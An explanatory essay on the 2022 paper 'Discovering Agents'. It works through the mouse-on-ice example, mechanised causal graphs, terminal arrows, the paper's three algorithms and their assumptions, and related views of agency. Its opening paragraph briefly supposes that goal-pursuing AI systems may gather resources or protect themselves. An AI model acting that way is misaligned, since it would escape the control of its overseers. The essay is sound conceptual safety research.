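# The mouse on ice in "Discovering Agents" and the causal definition of an agent

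## The mouse on ice and the definition it illustrates

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is roughly a system that acts in order to bring something about. People, animals and firms are the standard examples. The concept matters to AI safety researchers because a system that competently pursues a goal may keep pursuing it in conditions its designers never anticipated, and may gather resources or protect itself along the way. They often analyse a system by drawing a diagram of what it decides, what it values and what connects the two. To draw the diagram, modellers have to identify which parts of the system make the decisions, and they have often just assumed an answer.

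In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and four colleagues, most of the team from the AI company DeepMind, wanted to replace that assumption with an experiment. The paper starts by contrasting a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Each is optimal for some outcome, so measuring how well it suits that outcome can't distinguish them. The difference appears when circumstances change. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably charge something else. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would run past it.

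"Discovering Agents" informally defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or way of choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently.

### Three squares, some ice and a piece of cheese

"Discovering Agents" makes this precise with causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The arrows are defined by *interventions*, in which an experimenter sets a variable from outside, in place of whatever normally determines it, and sees what responds. If the experimenter moves a mouse one square to the right, its chance of finding cheese may change, but the choice it made a moment earlier won't. So the graph has an arrow from the mouse's position to its reward but none from its position back to its choice. An experimenter can also make a softer change, which alters how a variable responds to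 its causes without fixing its value, as scattering sand on an icy floor would.

The mouse is the smallest example in the paper. It stands in the middle of three squares, and its choice, D, is to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its position afterwards, X, matches the choice with probability p = 0.75. Otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse can't see which. The mouse's reward, U, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The graph of these variables is the chain D → X → U.

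A mouse that sets off to the right can get the cheese in two ways. It can arrive on the right and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or it can slip to the left when the cheese is on that side, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total probability of getting the cheese is therefore 0.70. Setting off to the left succeeds in exactly the cases where setting off to the right fails, so its probability of success is 0.30.

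For any p and q, going right pays pq + (1−p)(1−q) and going left pays (1−p)q + p(1−q). Subtract and factor, and the advantage of going right is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Each bracket is positive when its probability is above one half and negative when it is below, so the best choice flips from the original only when exactly one of p and q crosses one half. If both cross, the mouse should still choose right, because the cheese is usually on the left and the ice usually carries the mouse in the direction opposite to its choice. If either equals one half, the choice makes no difference.

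| p | q | Going right pays | Going left pays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.46 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

The row for p = 0.55 is a problem for a popular description of the example. According to zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), in which the paper's first author introduced it to a wider audience, the mouse is an agent because it will adapt if it knows that the ice has become more slippery. At p = 0.55 the ice is much more slippery than at 0.75, but the mouse still has no reason to change its choice. At p = 0.5 it has no influence over where it ends up. The mouse changes its choice only below p = 0.5, where slipping is more likely than not and its controls are in effect reversed. At p = 0 it could steer perfectly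 by always choosing the side it doesn't want. Kenton and colleagues state the condition correctly when they work through the example in the paper.

An experimenter who tried only values of p between 0.55 and 0.95 would see the mouse go right every time, and might conclude that it was no more an agent than the rock. The remark in the post would be true of a mouse that doesn't always take the better option. Suppose the chance that it goes right is 1/(1 + e^(−5a)), where a is the advantage of going right. It then goes right 88% of the time at p = 0.75 and 60% of the time at p = 0.55, and every change in the ice changes how often it goes right. Kenton and colleagues assume an agent that always picks the best option, so their mouse changes direction only when the other side becomes better.

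### Mechanisms, and what the mouse has to know

So far p and q have been fixed numbers. To represent an experiment that changes them, *Discovering Agents* gives them nodes of their own. D, X and U are *object-level variables*, which stand for things that happen in one episode, here one run for the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which fixes how it depends on its causes. X̃ sets the chance of slipping, and so p. Ũ sets where the cheese tends to be, and so q. D̃ is the mouse's *decision rule*, which is what it does given what it observes. This mouse observes nothing before it sets off, so its rule is either "go right" or "go left". (An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules, so with a single decision the policy is just that rule.) *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's summary of the work,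 uses the plainer labels iciness, cheese distribution and policy for the three mechanisms.

A graph that shows both layers is a *mechanised causal graph*. Its distinctive feature is that it allows arrows between mechanisms. Causal modellers usually assume there are none. Altitude affects temperature, for example, and countries differ in how much of their land is high, but the physical law that connects altitude to temperature is the same everywhere. Agents break the assumption. Change X̃ so that p falls from 0.75 to 0.25, leave the cheese as it was, and the mouse's rule switches from right to left. So the graph needs an arrow X̃ → D̃. Change Ũ so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the rule switches again, which gives Ũ → D̃. These two arrows are the definition in graphical form. The rock has no counterpart to them, because whatever fixed its size did not respond to the width of the pipe. (The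 arrow from Ũ also carries a label, "terminal", which marks the cheese as something the mouse wants for its own sake.)

All of this assumes that a modeller has already chosen the variables D, X and U. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) state explicitly in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* that their method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

The short wording of the definition also leaves out the condition that the mouse must be able to find out about the change, which Kenton and colleagues call being *aware* of it. If somebody secretly swaps the floor and the mouse still goes right on the first run afterwards, it hasn't failed the test. They explain awareness by imagining that the mouse is put into the same world many times and learns from earlier runs. A change to a mechanism holds on every run, so the mouse can learn about it, and the experimenter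 reads off the new decision rule once the mouse's behaviour has settled. An object-level intervention happens on one particular run after the learning is over, so the mouse can't prepare for it. With people the procedure is quicker, because the experimenter can tell them about the change.

Awareness in this sense doesn't require experience. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts a version of the definition that includes the word "aware", describes the resulting notion of agency as functional and not phenomenal, which is the philosophers' term for relating to conscious experience. Awareness does require that the system learns or can take in information. Whether a system that has stopped learning qualifies depends on whether one counts the process that produced it as part of the system.

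### Earlier accounts of agency

Kenton and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of agents as systems moved by reasons. Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires and chose rationally based on them. The stance is justified when it helps us predict what the thing will do. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as an elaboration of this idea or an alternative to it, depending on how one interprets Dennett.

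The mouse shows where the causal and predictive views of agency could differ. At p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, "it will do whatever is most likely to get it the cheese" is a good prediction, but so is "it always goes right". Mentioning the mouse's desire for cheese helps only when the ice or the cheese changes and the two predictions differ. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes the predictive view, holding that a reason moves a system, in Dennett's sense, if citing the reason is useful for predicting the system's behaviour. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who had both worked on the causal definition, are among the paper's co-authors. The paper also measures goal-directedness by degree, whereas the 2022 definition only classifies a system as an agent or not.

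Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts with optimisation and turns to agents later. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. A team of builders, together with its materials and site, qualifies because the builders will rebuild walls that are taken down overnight. A ball in a valley also qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever it is placed.

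Kenton and colleagues admire the proposal but point out that it leaves open which part of such a system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint accepts this for some systems, such as a growing tree, where he thinks it makes no sense to ask which part does the optimising. But a safety analyst who wants to know what a system's decisions are aimed at needs an answer. Flint also discusses how easily a tiny change, such as editing a few memory registers in a robot, can give a system a new target. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this property would help to locate the decision, because intervening on almost any variable changes the distribution of outcomes.

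The kind of disturbance differs as well. Flint's basic test moves things while the rules stay the same, so the ball is pushed and rolls back. Kenton and colleagues change the rules by which actions have effects, so reversing the ice beneath the mouse is relevant to their definition, but pushing the mouse onto the wrong square is not.

Scott Garrabrant's account is the closest of the four. In *Saving Time* (2021), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he writes that "agency is time travel", meaning that an agent is a means by which the future affects the past. The mouse's graph can be read this way. At the object level the choice comes before the reward, but the arrows between mechanisms run the other way, from the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese back to the rule for choosing. Garrabrant explains that an abstract model of the consequences comes before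 the choice, and the choice comes before the real consequences, so nothing actually travels backwards. In the mouse's repeated runs, memory plays the role of this model, since slips on earlier runs shape the rule that the mouse follows later. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives a household example. Mr Jones runs his sprinkler because water makes the grass green, and if somebody replaced his lawn with a type of grass that needs less water, he might well run it less.

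### Two objections to compression

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already formalised Dennett's stance mathematically, and Kenton and colleagues present their own definition partly as an improvement on that attempt. Orseau and colleagues describe a system both as a *device*, a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and as an *agent*, which has a goal and is assumed to usually take the best action for it. Each description assigns a probability to the observed behaviour, and Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, converts the two probabilities into a probability that the system is an agent. In a gridworld with four coloured balloons, this method favoured the agent description by more than 900 to one for an object that went straight to the magenta balloon, and the device description by a far larger margin for an object that ran in circles. Kenton and colleagues use the term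 *compression* for this approach because it treats an agent as something whose behaviour a goal describes very briefly.

"Discovering Agents" raises two objections to identifying agents by whether a goal shortens the description of their behaviour. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as one choice between left and right, any description of its policy is already so short that a goal can't shorten it. Second, because the method considers only what the system actually does, it may count things that are optimal by accident, such as the rock, as agents.

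The mouse example supports the complaint about small choices. The formulas from the balloon experiment also apply to a mouse that runs T times under the original conditions and goes right k times. Every run starts the same way, so the device description needs only one rule for how often the mouse goes right. It gives this record a probability of k!(T−k)!/(T+1)!. The agent description, with cheese as the goal, gives the same probability, so the odds between the two descriptions stay at 1:1 whatever the mouse does, even after a million runs.

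The odds shift in favour of an agent if the ice changes. Suppose the mouse makes ten runs at p = 0.75 and ten at p = 0.25, and learns at once, so that it goes right ten times and then left ten times. All twenty moves are the best available, and the agent description gives the record a probability of 1/21. Describing the mouse as a device whose moves don't depend on the ice gives a probability of about one in 3.9 million, so the odds in favour of an agent are roughly 185,000 to one. Describing it as a device with a separate rule for each kind of ice gives 1/121, which reduces the odds to about six to one, though further kinds of change would raise them again. The objection therefore holds for a mouse in one unchanging world, but it is much weaker once the record includes the interventions that the causal definition requires.

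The complaint about the rock is weaker. Orseau and colleagues discuss a falling stone and prefer the physical explanation, since anyone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. The rock in the pipe doesn't move, and whether it counts as an agent depends on which goals the observer considers. We can treat its size as its only output, with 1,000 possible sizes, exactly one of which blocks the pipe. If the observer considers only the goal of blocking this pipe, the same formulas favour an agent by 500 to one, which is the error that Kenton and colleagues predict. If the observer considers 1,000 equally likely goals, each requiring a different size, the odds are exactly even. The error comes from choosing the goal after seeing that the rock fits it.

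Part of the complaint still holds. Under the original conditions, the cheese-seeking mouse behaves identically to a clockwork toy that always heads right, so no method that uses only their behaviour there can classify one as an agent and the other as a device. A few runs with the ice reversed will distinguish them. The method of Orseau and colleagues could use those runs too, but collecting them is not part of the method. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own predictive measure, which can attribute to a system a goal that fits its behaviour in one setting but not in another. They suggest applying the measure to data from interventions.

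## How the algorithms find the agent in the mouse's world

Kenton and colleagues present three algorithms. Algorithm 1 uses the results of interventions to draw a mechanised causal graph. Algorithm 2 converts that graph into a *game graph*, which labels every variable as a decision, a utility (something an agent wants) or chance. Algorithm 3 converts a game graph back into a mechanised one. The experimenter supplies the variables and the results of the interventions, but doesn't label D as a decision or specify that the mouse wants cheese.

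### Changing one run or every run

The mouse can adapt to a lasting change in the ice, but not to one that affects only a single run. When p drops from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.30 if the drop affects only one run, and 0.70 if the drop lasts and the mouse has adapted to it.

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues call the single-run change a *post-policy* intervention, because it comes after the agents have chosen their policies. They call the lasting change a *pre-policy* intervention. In the mouse's graph, a post-policy intervention corresponds to an object-level intervention, and a pre-policy one to a mechanism intervention. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to changes that only some of the agents can see before they decide.

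Only a lasting change can reveal an arrow into the decision rule D̃. (For complete precision, Kenton and colleagues note, the experimenter would have to watch infinitely many runs to read off the new rule.)

An appendix to "Discovering Agents" uses a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward, to explain where an arrow between mechanisms comes from. In a diagram of two full rounds, the program's rule in round two depends on its choice and reward in round one, and that reward depends on the reward mechanism. If the diagram omits the first round's choice and reward, an arrow runs directly from the reward mechanism to the rule. The last step merges the two rounds' copies of each mechanism into one variable. Setting the merged variable means setting both copies, and observing it means observing the later one. In the same way, the mouse's arrow Ũ → D̃ is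 shorthand for a history of runs in which the cheese turned up more often on one side.

Parts of this apparatus date from 2002, when the statistician Philip Dawid drew diagrams in which a parameter variable governs each variable. He acknowledged that the parameters might be linked but didn't study the links. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that his parameter variables have no parents. Without links between those variables, a diagram would look the same for the mouse and for a clockwork toy that always goes right.

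Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, contributed the graphs with decisions and utilities. They also defined one decision as *strategically relevant* to another when, roughly, the best rule for one can depend on the rule for the other. Hammond and colleagues extended relevance to every mechanism, including the slipperiness of ice, and drew it as arrows, but they start from a game whose decisions and utilities are already labelled. Kenton and colleagues remove the labels and try to recover them by experiment.

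### Seven arrows out of thirty

The mouse's world has six variables: D, X, U and their mechanisms D̃, X̃ and Ũ. Algorithm 1 begins with *leave-one-out* causal discovery, which tests all 30 ordered pairs of a possible cause and a possible effect. For each pair, the experimenter fixes the other four variables, varies the possible cause and checks whether the possible effect changes. If it changes under at least one setting of the other four, the algorithm draws an arrow from the cause to the effect.

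Varying D changes the chance that the mouse ends up on the right from 75% to 25%, so there is an arrow D → X. Varying X changes the chance of cheese from 90% to 10%, so there is an arrow X → U. There is no arrow D → U, because the experimenter holds the other variables fixed, including X, and a mouse held on the right finds cheese 90% of the time whatever it chose. Each mechanism also has an arrow to its own variable, for a total of five arrows.

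The last two are the arrows between mechanisms, X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. The table gives the rule the mouse follows after relearning in each of seven worlds, assuming it goes right when both choices are equally good.

| Ice (p) | Cheese (q) | Right pays | Left pays | Settled rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
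| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right (tie) |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right (tie) |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right (tie) |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right (tie) |

The first three rows are enough to reveal both arrows. The other 23 pairs show no effect. For example, forcing the mouse to go left on every run doesn't change the ice, and moving the mouse by hand on one run after it has finished learning doesn't change its rule.

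As we saw, the mouse's response to the ice doesn't show up if p stays above one half. It also doesn't show up if we try every value of p but leave q at 0.5, because nothing about the ice then matters to the mouse. The method therefore has to try many settings of the variables it holds fixed, which takes a lot of work.

### Which arrow shows what the mouse wants

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only as a means to the cheese. Algorithm 1 distinguishes the two with *structural mechanism interventions*, which make a variable independent of its object-level causes in a way that the agent can learn about. When q = 0.5, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so the reward does not depend on the mouse's position. When p = 0.5, the position does not depend on the mouse's choice.

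An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is *terminal* if Ṽ still responds to W̃ when the variables directly downstream of W no longer depend on W, but stops responding when the variables directly downstream of V no longer depend on V.

The arrow X̃ → D̃ isn't terminal, because the mouse stops responding to the ice when the reward is cut off from the mouse's position. The reward is the only variable directly downstream of that position. With it cut off at q = 0.5, the mouse goes right whether p is 0.75 or 0.25.

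For the arrow Ũ → D̃, the reward has no downstream effects to cut, so the mouse's response to moving the cheese is enough to meet the first condition. The experimenter then sets p to 0.5, so that the mouse's choice has no effect on its position. Now the mouse goes right whether the cheese is mostly on the right or mostly on the left. Its choice no longer responds to moving the cheese, as the second condition requires, so the arrow is terminal.

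The second condition excludes things that merely track the cheese. For example, a toy car could have a cord running from its steering to the cheese dispenser, so that moving the dispenser left turns the wheels left. The car's rule responds to Ũ, and at p = 0.75 the car does as well as the mouse. But the rule also responds at p = 0.5, where the car's direction makes no difference to where it ends up, so Algorithm 1 doesn't label the arrow terminal. The car would pass the simpler test in Kenton and colleagues' forum post, which describes terminal arrows "roughly" as those that would remain if the variable had no outgoing arrows.

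### From arrows to labels and back

Algorithm 2 uses only the terminal arrows. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility if one leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. The mouse's graph has a single terminal arrow, Ũ → D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable. The algorithm gives the same colour to decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect, and each colour stands for one agent. D and U therefore share a colour, and the algorithm finds one agent, the mouse.

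Because the labels depend only on terminal arrows, some gaps in the experiment affect the result more than others. If the experimenter keeps p above one half, Algorithm 1 misses X̃ → D̃, but Algorithm 2 still returns the correct game graph. But it would return the same graph for the toy car, because the two behave differently only when p is one half or less. If the experimenter keeps q above one half, Algorithm 1 misses Ũ → D̃, and Algorithm 2 finds no agent, even if the mouse visibly reversed direction when the ice changed.

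Algorithm 3 is for a modeller who already has a game graph and wants to know what it implies about adaptation. It gives every variable a mechanism, then uses a graphical test from Koller and Milch, called *s-reachability*, to determine which mechanisms should have arrows to D̃. Roughly, a variable passes if a change in how it works could alter what the agent should expect to gain from its choice, given what the agent has observed. The ice and the cheese both pass. A logbook recording whether the mouse ate would fail, because the way the logbook works doesn't affect the mouse's chance of getting cheese. An arrow is terminal if it comes from the mechanism of one of the agent's utilities and the decision can affect that utility without going through another one. The printed algorithm doesn't state the restriction to utilities, but the accompanying text and the proofs do. Without it, the algorithm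 would label X̃ → D̃ as terminal.

Under the assumptions described below, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 to a game graph returns the same graph. Applying them in the opposite order can lose information. For example, the toy car's graph contains an arrow Ũ → D̃ that isn't terminal, so Algorithm 2 labels every node as chance, and Algorithm 3 then doesn't restore the arrow.

### The conditions for a correct answer

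Identifying agents requires some assumptions, because almost any behaviour is optimal for some goal. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that every variable counts as a rational agent if its utility is allowed to be constant, since all choices are then equally good. To exclude empty cases, they define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two situations. The toy car still meets this definition, because its behaviour varies and is optimal under a constant utility. They say the assumptions in "Discovering Agents" make it possible to identify which variables are agents and what those agents value.

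Kenton and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if a real system is a game between agents and meets five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns the true game graph.

The first assumption is that causal paths from decisions to utilities connect each agent's variables, and that no two agents share a utility. The mouse example satisfies it because D affects U through X. If a second mouse also had U as its reward, Algorithm 2 would colour both mice as one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this assumption the most restrictive of the five and call the others "more benign".

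That seems generous to the second assumption in "Discovering Agents", that every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, after any change to the mechanisms. A mouse that has stopped exploring might never discover that left has become the better choice at p = 0.25. It would keep going right, and the experimenter would conclude that it doesn't respond to the ice.

The algorithms can still succeed when this assumption fails. The imperfect mouse described earlier doesn't always take the better option, but its rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, and it goes right exactly half the time whenever p or q is one half. The algorithms would give it the same graph as the perfect mouse, and would need a narrower range of p to do so.

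The third assumption is that the mouse breaks ties in a fixed order, for example by always going right when both choices have the same expected reward. Suppose instead that in a tie the mouse picks whichever direction makes it more likely to end up on the right. At q = 0.5 it would then go right at p = 0.75 and left at p = 0.25. It would still respond to the ice after the link between position and reward was cut, so Algorithm 2 would label X a utility. That label makes some sense, since such a mouse does care a little about where it stands, but it doesn't match the graph we started with. Hammond and colleagues instead allow an agent to choose any of its best rules and then ask what holds across all the possible outcomes.

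According to the fourth assumption, only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. A technician could reverse the ice whenever the cheese changes sides, so that a mouse heading right still usually gets it. The ice would then adapt for the sake of the reward, and Algorithm 2 would label X a decision. The assumption requires the true graph to label it as one too. This is reasonable, because the technician is making a decision, but the proof that the algorithms never label a non-decision as a decision relies directly on this assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adaptation of this kind is enough for agency.

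Finally, the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. The mouse's position can depend on its choice in four such ways: it always matches the choice, is always the opposite, is always left, or is always right. Changing p produces only the first two and mixtures of them, so strictly the experimenter also needs a way to put the mouse on either side regardless of its choice. The proof uses this to make every link between a decision and a utility a perfect copy, and then to reverse one of the links. For the mouse, that means setting p to 1 and changing q from 1 to 0, which makes any mouse that wants cheese choose the other side.

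The algorithms can find the decision under weaker conditions. The model has to include the utility, or something on the way to it, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter also has to be able to make a change that alters the best choice, and the agent has to be able to respond to it. But Kenton and colleagues warn that the algorithms may then also report decisions that don't exist.

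### Could anyone run the experiment?

A reader of the forum post by Kenton and colleagues asked in a comment how much computation the method would take. Zachary Kenton hadn't considered the question in detail, but he thought the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables.

This is right for the number of pairs, which is N(N − 1). Six variables make 30 pairs and twenty make 380. But leave-one-out discovery may have to try every combination of settings for the other N − 2 variables. If each variable has only two settings, that is 16 combinations per pair for the mouse and 262,144 per pair for a system with twenty variables. Total comparisons rise from 480 to almost 100 million. Two settings are also too few, since the table above uses three values each for p and q. And whenever a mechanism changes, the system has to learn again before the experimenter can determine its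 new rule.

The algorithm does most of its testing on pairs of variables with no arrow between them. It can stop testing a pair as soon as it finds a response, but it has to run every possible test to rule out an arrow. Seven worlds were enough for the mouse's decision rule only because we already knew the payoff formula, and so knew that testing more worlds wouldn't change the result.

Kenton and colleagues mention in a footnote that there are faster discovery algorithms, though these usually require further assumptions. In his reply, Kenton also suggested merging variables to make the problem smaller. He expected this to preserve whether a system contains any agent, but not the number of agents or the labels on particular variables. He said he had no results on this yet.

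Tom Everitt, another co-author, took a different view in the same discussion, writing that the work's main value is conceptual clarification and that it is "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist. When a commenter objected that the paper repeatedly refers to "empirical data" and "real systems", Everitt conceded that he had put it too strongly. He replied that it does matter that experiments could detect agents in principle, because this grounds our thinking even when nobody can run the experiments. But he said that an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment is not possible, "at least not yet", and that he never saw automatic inference as the purpose of these diagrams.

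The paper's wording gives the commenter some support. Its abstract speaks of discovering agents "from empirical data", and its introduction says that the experiments can be run on real systems or used as thought experiments. The worked examples, however, fit Everitt's description. Kenton and colleagues work out the mouse's graph by reasoning about what an optimal mouse would do, not by recording what a mouse did. They think automation is most promising in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run, and a simulated mouse could go through all seven worlds in the table.

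Even in a simulation, somebody has to decide which variables are mechanisms before the first test. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote the paper by Hammond and colleagues, doubted in the same thread that this can always be done objectively. He thought the definition gives some conceptual clarity but does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

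## A thermostat, a trained policy and a mouse that can see the cheese

The mouse on ice relearns whenever its world changes, which many simpler devices built for a purpose can't do. Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below 20°C, and somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The next time the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on indefinitely. Switching it on now has the opposite effect, much as the mouse's choice does when the ice is reversed, but the thermostat keeps following the same rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

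"Discovering Agents" adds that the thermostat's designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the heater. A thermostat together with the process that created it therefore adapts, and the paper counts this larger system as an agent. It treats reinforcement learning the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Training produces a policy, and developers usually then freeze its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent, but the finished policy "in general" is not.

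Kenton and colleagues regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, though they admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient. Someone who looks inside a thermostat can see that its switch closes in the cold, but not why it closes then instead of in the heat. It does so because its designers wanted a warm room and knew what heaters do.

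The larger system passes the test too easily. The rock that happens to fit a pipe isn't an agent, but if a plumber cuts a stone to fit, the stone and the plumber together count as an agent, although the plumber does all the adapting. In a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to include a system's history. He thought the word "agent" carried too many associations and suggested "consequentialist" instead.

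### Three policies with frozen weights

Frozen policies can behave very differently from one another. One that was trained in the three-square world with the cheese always on the left might learn to always go left. It would still go left if the cheese were moved to the right, so it seems correct to say that it isn't an agent.

A second policy was trained in the same world, but it can see the squares and moves towards the cheese. When the cheese is moved to the right, the policy goes right too, even though it never found cheese there in training.

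A third policy is a language model that controls a character in a simulated world. When somebody lowers the gravity, the character's first few jumps carry it too far. The model infers the change from those jumps and makes the character jump less hard. It has adapted to a change in what its actions do, although its weights are the same as before.

Whether the second policy adapts depends on how the modeller represents the location of the cheese. If the cheese can be on a different side in each run, its location is an object-level variable, which the policy observes before it moves. The decision rule is "go to the side with the cheese". When the chance that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the policy goes left in 90% of runs instead of 10%, but it follows the same rule, so the graph has no arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule.

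Now suppose the cheese stays on one side for a long series of runs, and the modeller leaves out what the policy sees. The location of the cheese is then part of a mechanism, Ũ. The same policy has the rule "go right" when the cheese is on the right and "go left" when it is on the left, so the arrow Ũ → D̃ appears. The policy now looks like an agent under the informal definition.

Algorithm 1 is harder to satisfy. At p = 0.5, where the choice has no effect on where the mouse ends up, this policy still heads for the cheese, like the toy car with a cord from its steering to the cheese dispenser. The arrow isn't terminal, so the algorithms find no agent. On reversed ice, with p = 0.25, the policy heads for the cheese and reaches it in only 25% of runs, while a mouse that had learned to head away from the cheese would reach it in 75%. Like the thermostat, the policy responds to what it observes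 but not to changes in what its actions do.

The language model could manage both. If it makes several moves on reversed ice, it can respond to repeatedly slipping the wrong way by choosing the other side. But a modeller who treats the whole conversation as one run could still describe it as following one fixed rule, the function from everything the model has read so far to its next move. If each move is a separate run, the earlier moves count as past experience, and the rule for the next move depends on the ice.

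Kenton and colleagues don't discuss this case, although the words "in general" leave room for it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, by researchers at IBM, counts this kind of learning as adaptation. It builds on the 2022 definition to define *functional agency*, which requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adjust its behaviour when that relationship changes.

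The IBM researchers grade each condition. They say a thermostat has no adaptation, while a language model has "contextual" adaptation because it adjusts to the conversation without changing its weights. A robotic gripper that updates its policy when one of its fingers becomes less responsive has "parametric" adaptation. People have "reflective" adaptation because they can abandon a whole strategy and try another.

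### Which variables are mechanisms?

Ryan Carey raised a more general version of this problem when he doubted that anyone can always pick out the mechanisms objectively. In his comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues, he wrote that to apply the definition to a physical system, we need to know what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of what the system's actions do. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from representing a desire to save its queen. Leventov similarly complained that object-level variables are just the ones a modeller has chosen to put in the object-level graph.

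Tom Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on this division and said the paper should have emphasized Appendix B more. He said the appendix gives a natural division if one knows the object-level variables of a repeated game. The appendix, which includes the two-round bandit algorithm, contains no numbers, but the mouse example can provide some.

Suppose the mouse remembers only its last run. It repeats its choice if it got the cheese and switches if it didn't. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, going right succeeds with probability 0.70. If the mouse goes right in round one, it therefore has a 0.70 chance of succeeding and going right again. If it goes left, it has the same chance of failing and switching to the right. If q is 0.1 in both rounds, the probability of going right in round two is 0.30. The arrow between mechanisms represents this dependence on q once the diagram leaves out the events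 of round one.

The mouse's chance of getting the cheese in round two depends on when q changes. If q is 0.1 in both rounds, the chance is 0.58, because round one has given the mouse some evidence. If q falls to 0.1 only after round one, the mouse still goes right with probability 0.70, and its chance of getting the cheese is 0.42.

By this division, a mechanism stays the same from round to round, and an object-level variable takes a new value in each. When a system has obvious rounds, this is a good answer to the objection that the division is arbitrary. The mouse, for example, starts a new round each time somebody puts it back on the middle square. The answer helps less with the language model, because somebody still has to decide whether a round is a conversation or a single move.

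Leventov also disputed the assumption that policies stay fixed within a round, calling it "dangerously ignorant" for agents that can reflect and plan. People can change their policy after a single event, and others can anticipate this and plan around it. The full two-round diagram can represent part of what he describes, since it has arrows from the events of round one to the rule for round two. The compact graph, which the algorithms use, leaves those arrows out.

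Everitt answered that the reflex and the ant get their agency from elsewhere. Our spinal reflexes would be different if our species had evolved under other conditions, so he saw a reflex as the result of a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. But he also wanted to identify what he called "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit agency from the evolution, design or training that made them. He thought the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but humans would, because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He called these thoughts half-developed.

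The policy that always goes left and the policy that follows the cheese both fail this standard, since each would need retraining to cope with reversed ice. The language model passes, at least for the changes it can detect and work out how to handle. This seems a better test than whether the weights are frozen, because a system can learn without changing its weights.

### Measuring agency by degrees

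Another way to deal with borderline cases is to treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts. A person can put on a coat within minutes of feeling cold, whereas a species might need many generations to evolve thicker fur. On this view, a thermostat also adapts, but only as fast as its designers can replace it.

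They suggest measuring effectiveness by comparing performance with and without a change, for example by *regret*, the gap between what a system achieves and the best it could have achieved. The policy that follows the cheese has no regret on ordinary ice. On reversed ice its regret is 0.5, the difference between 75% and 25%. Four of their eight dimensions of agency are aspects of adaptation. The others include how many options a system has and how consistently it pursues a goal. They consider a human more agentic than a fish and a fish more agentic than a thermostat. But AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, pursues its goal more consistently than a human but has far fewer options.

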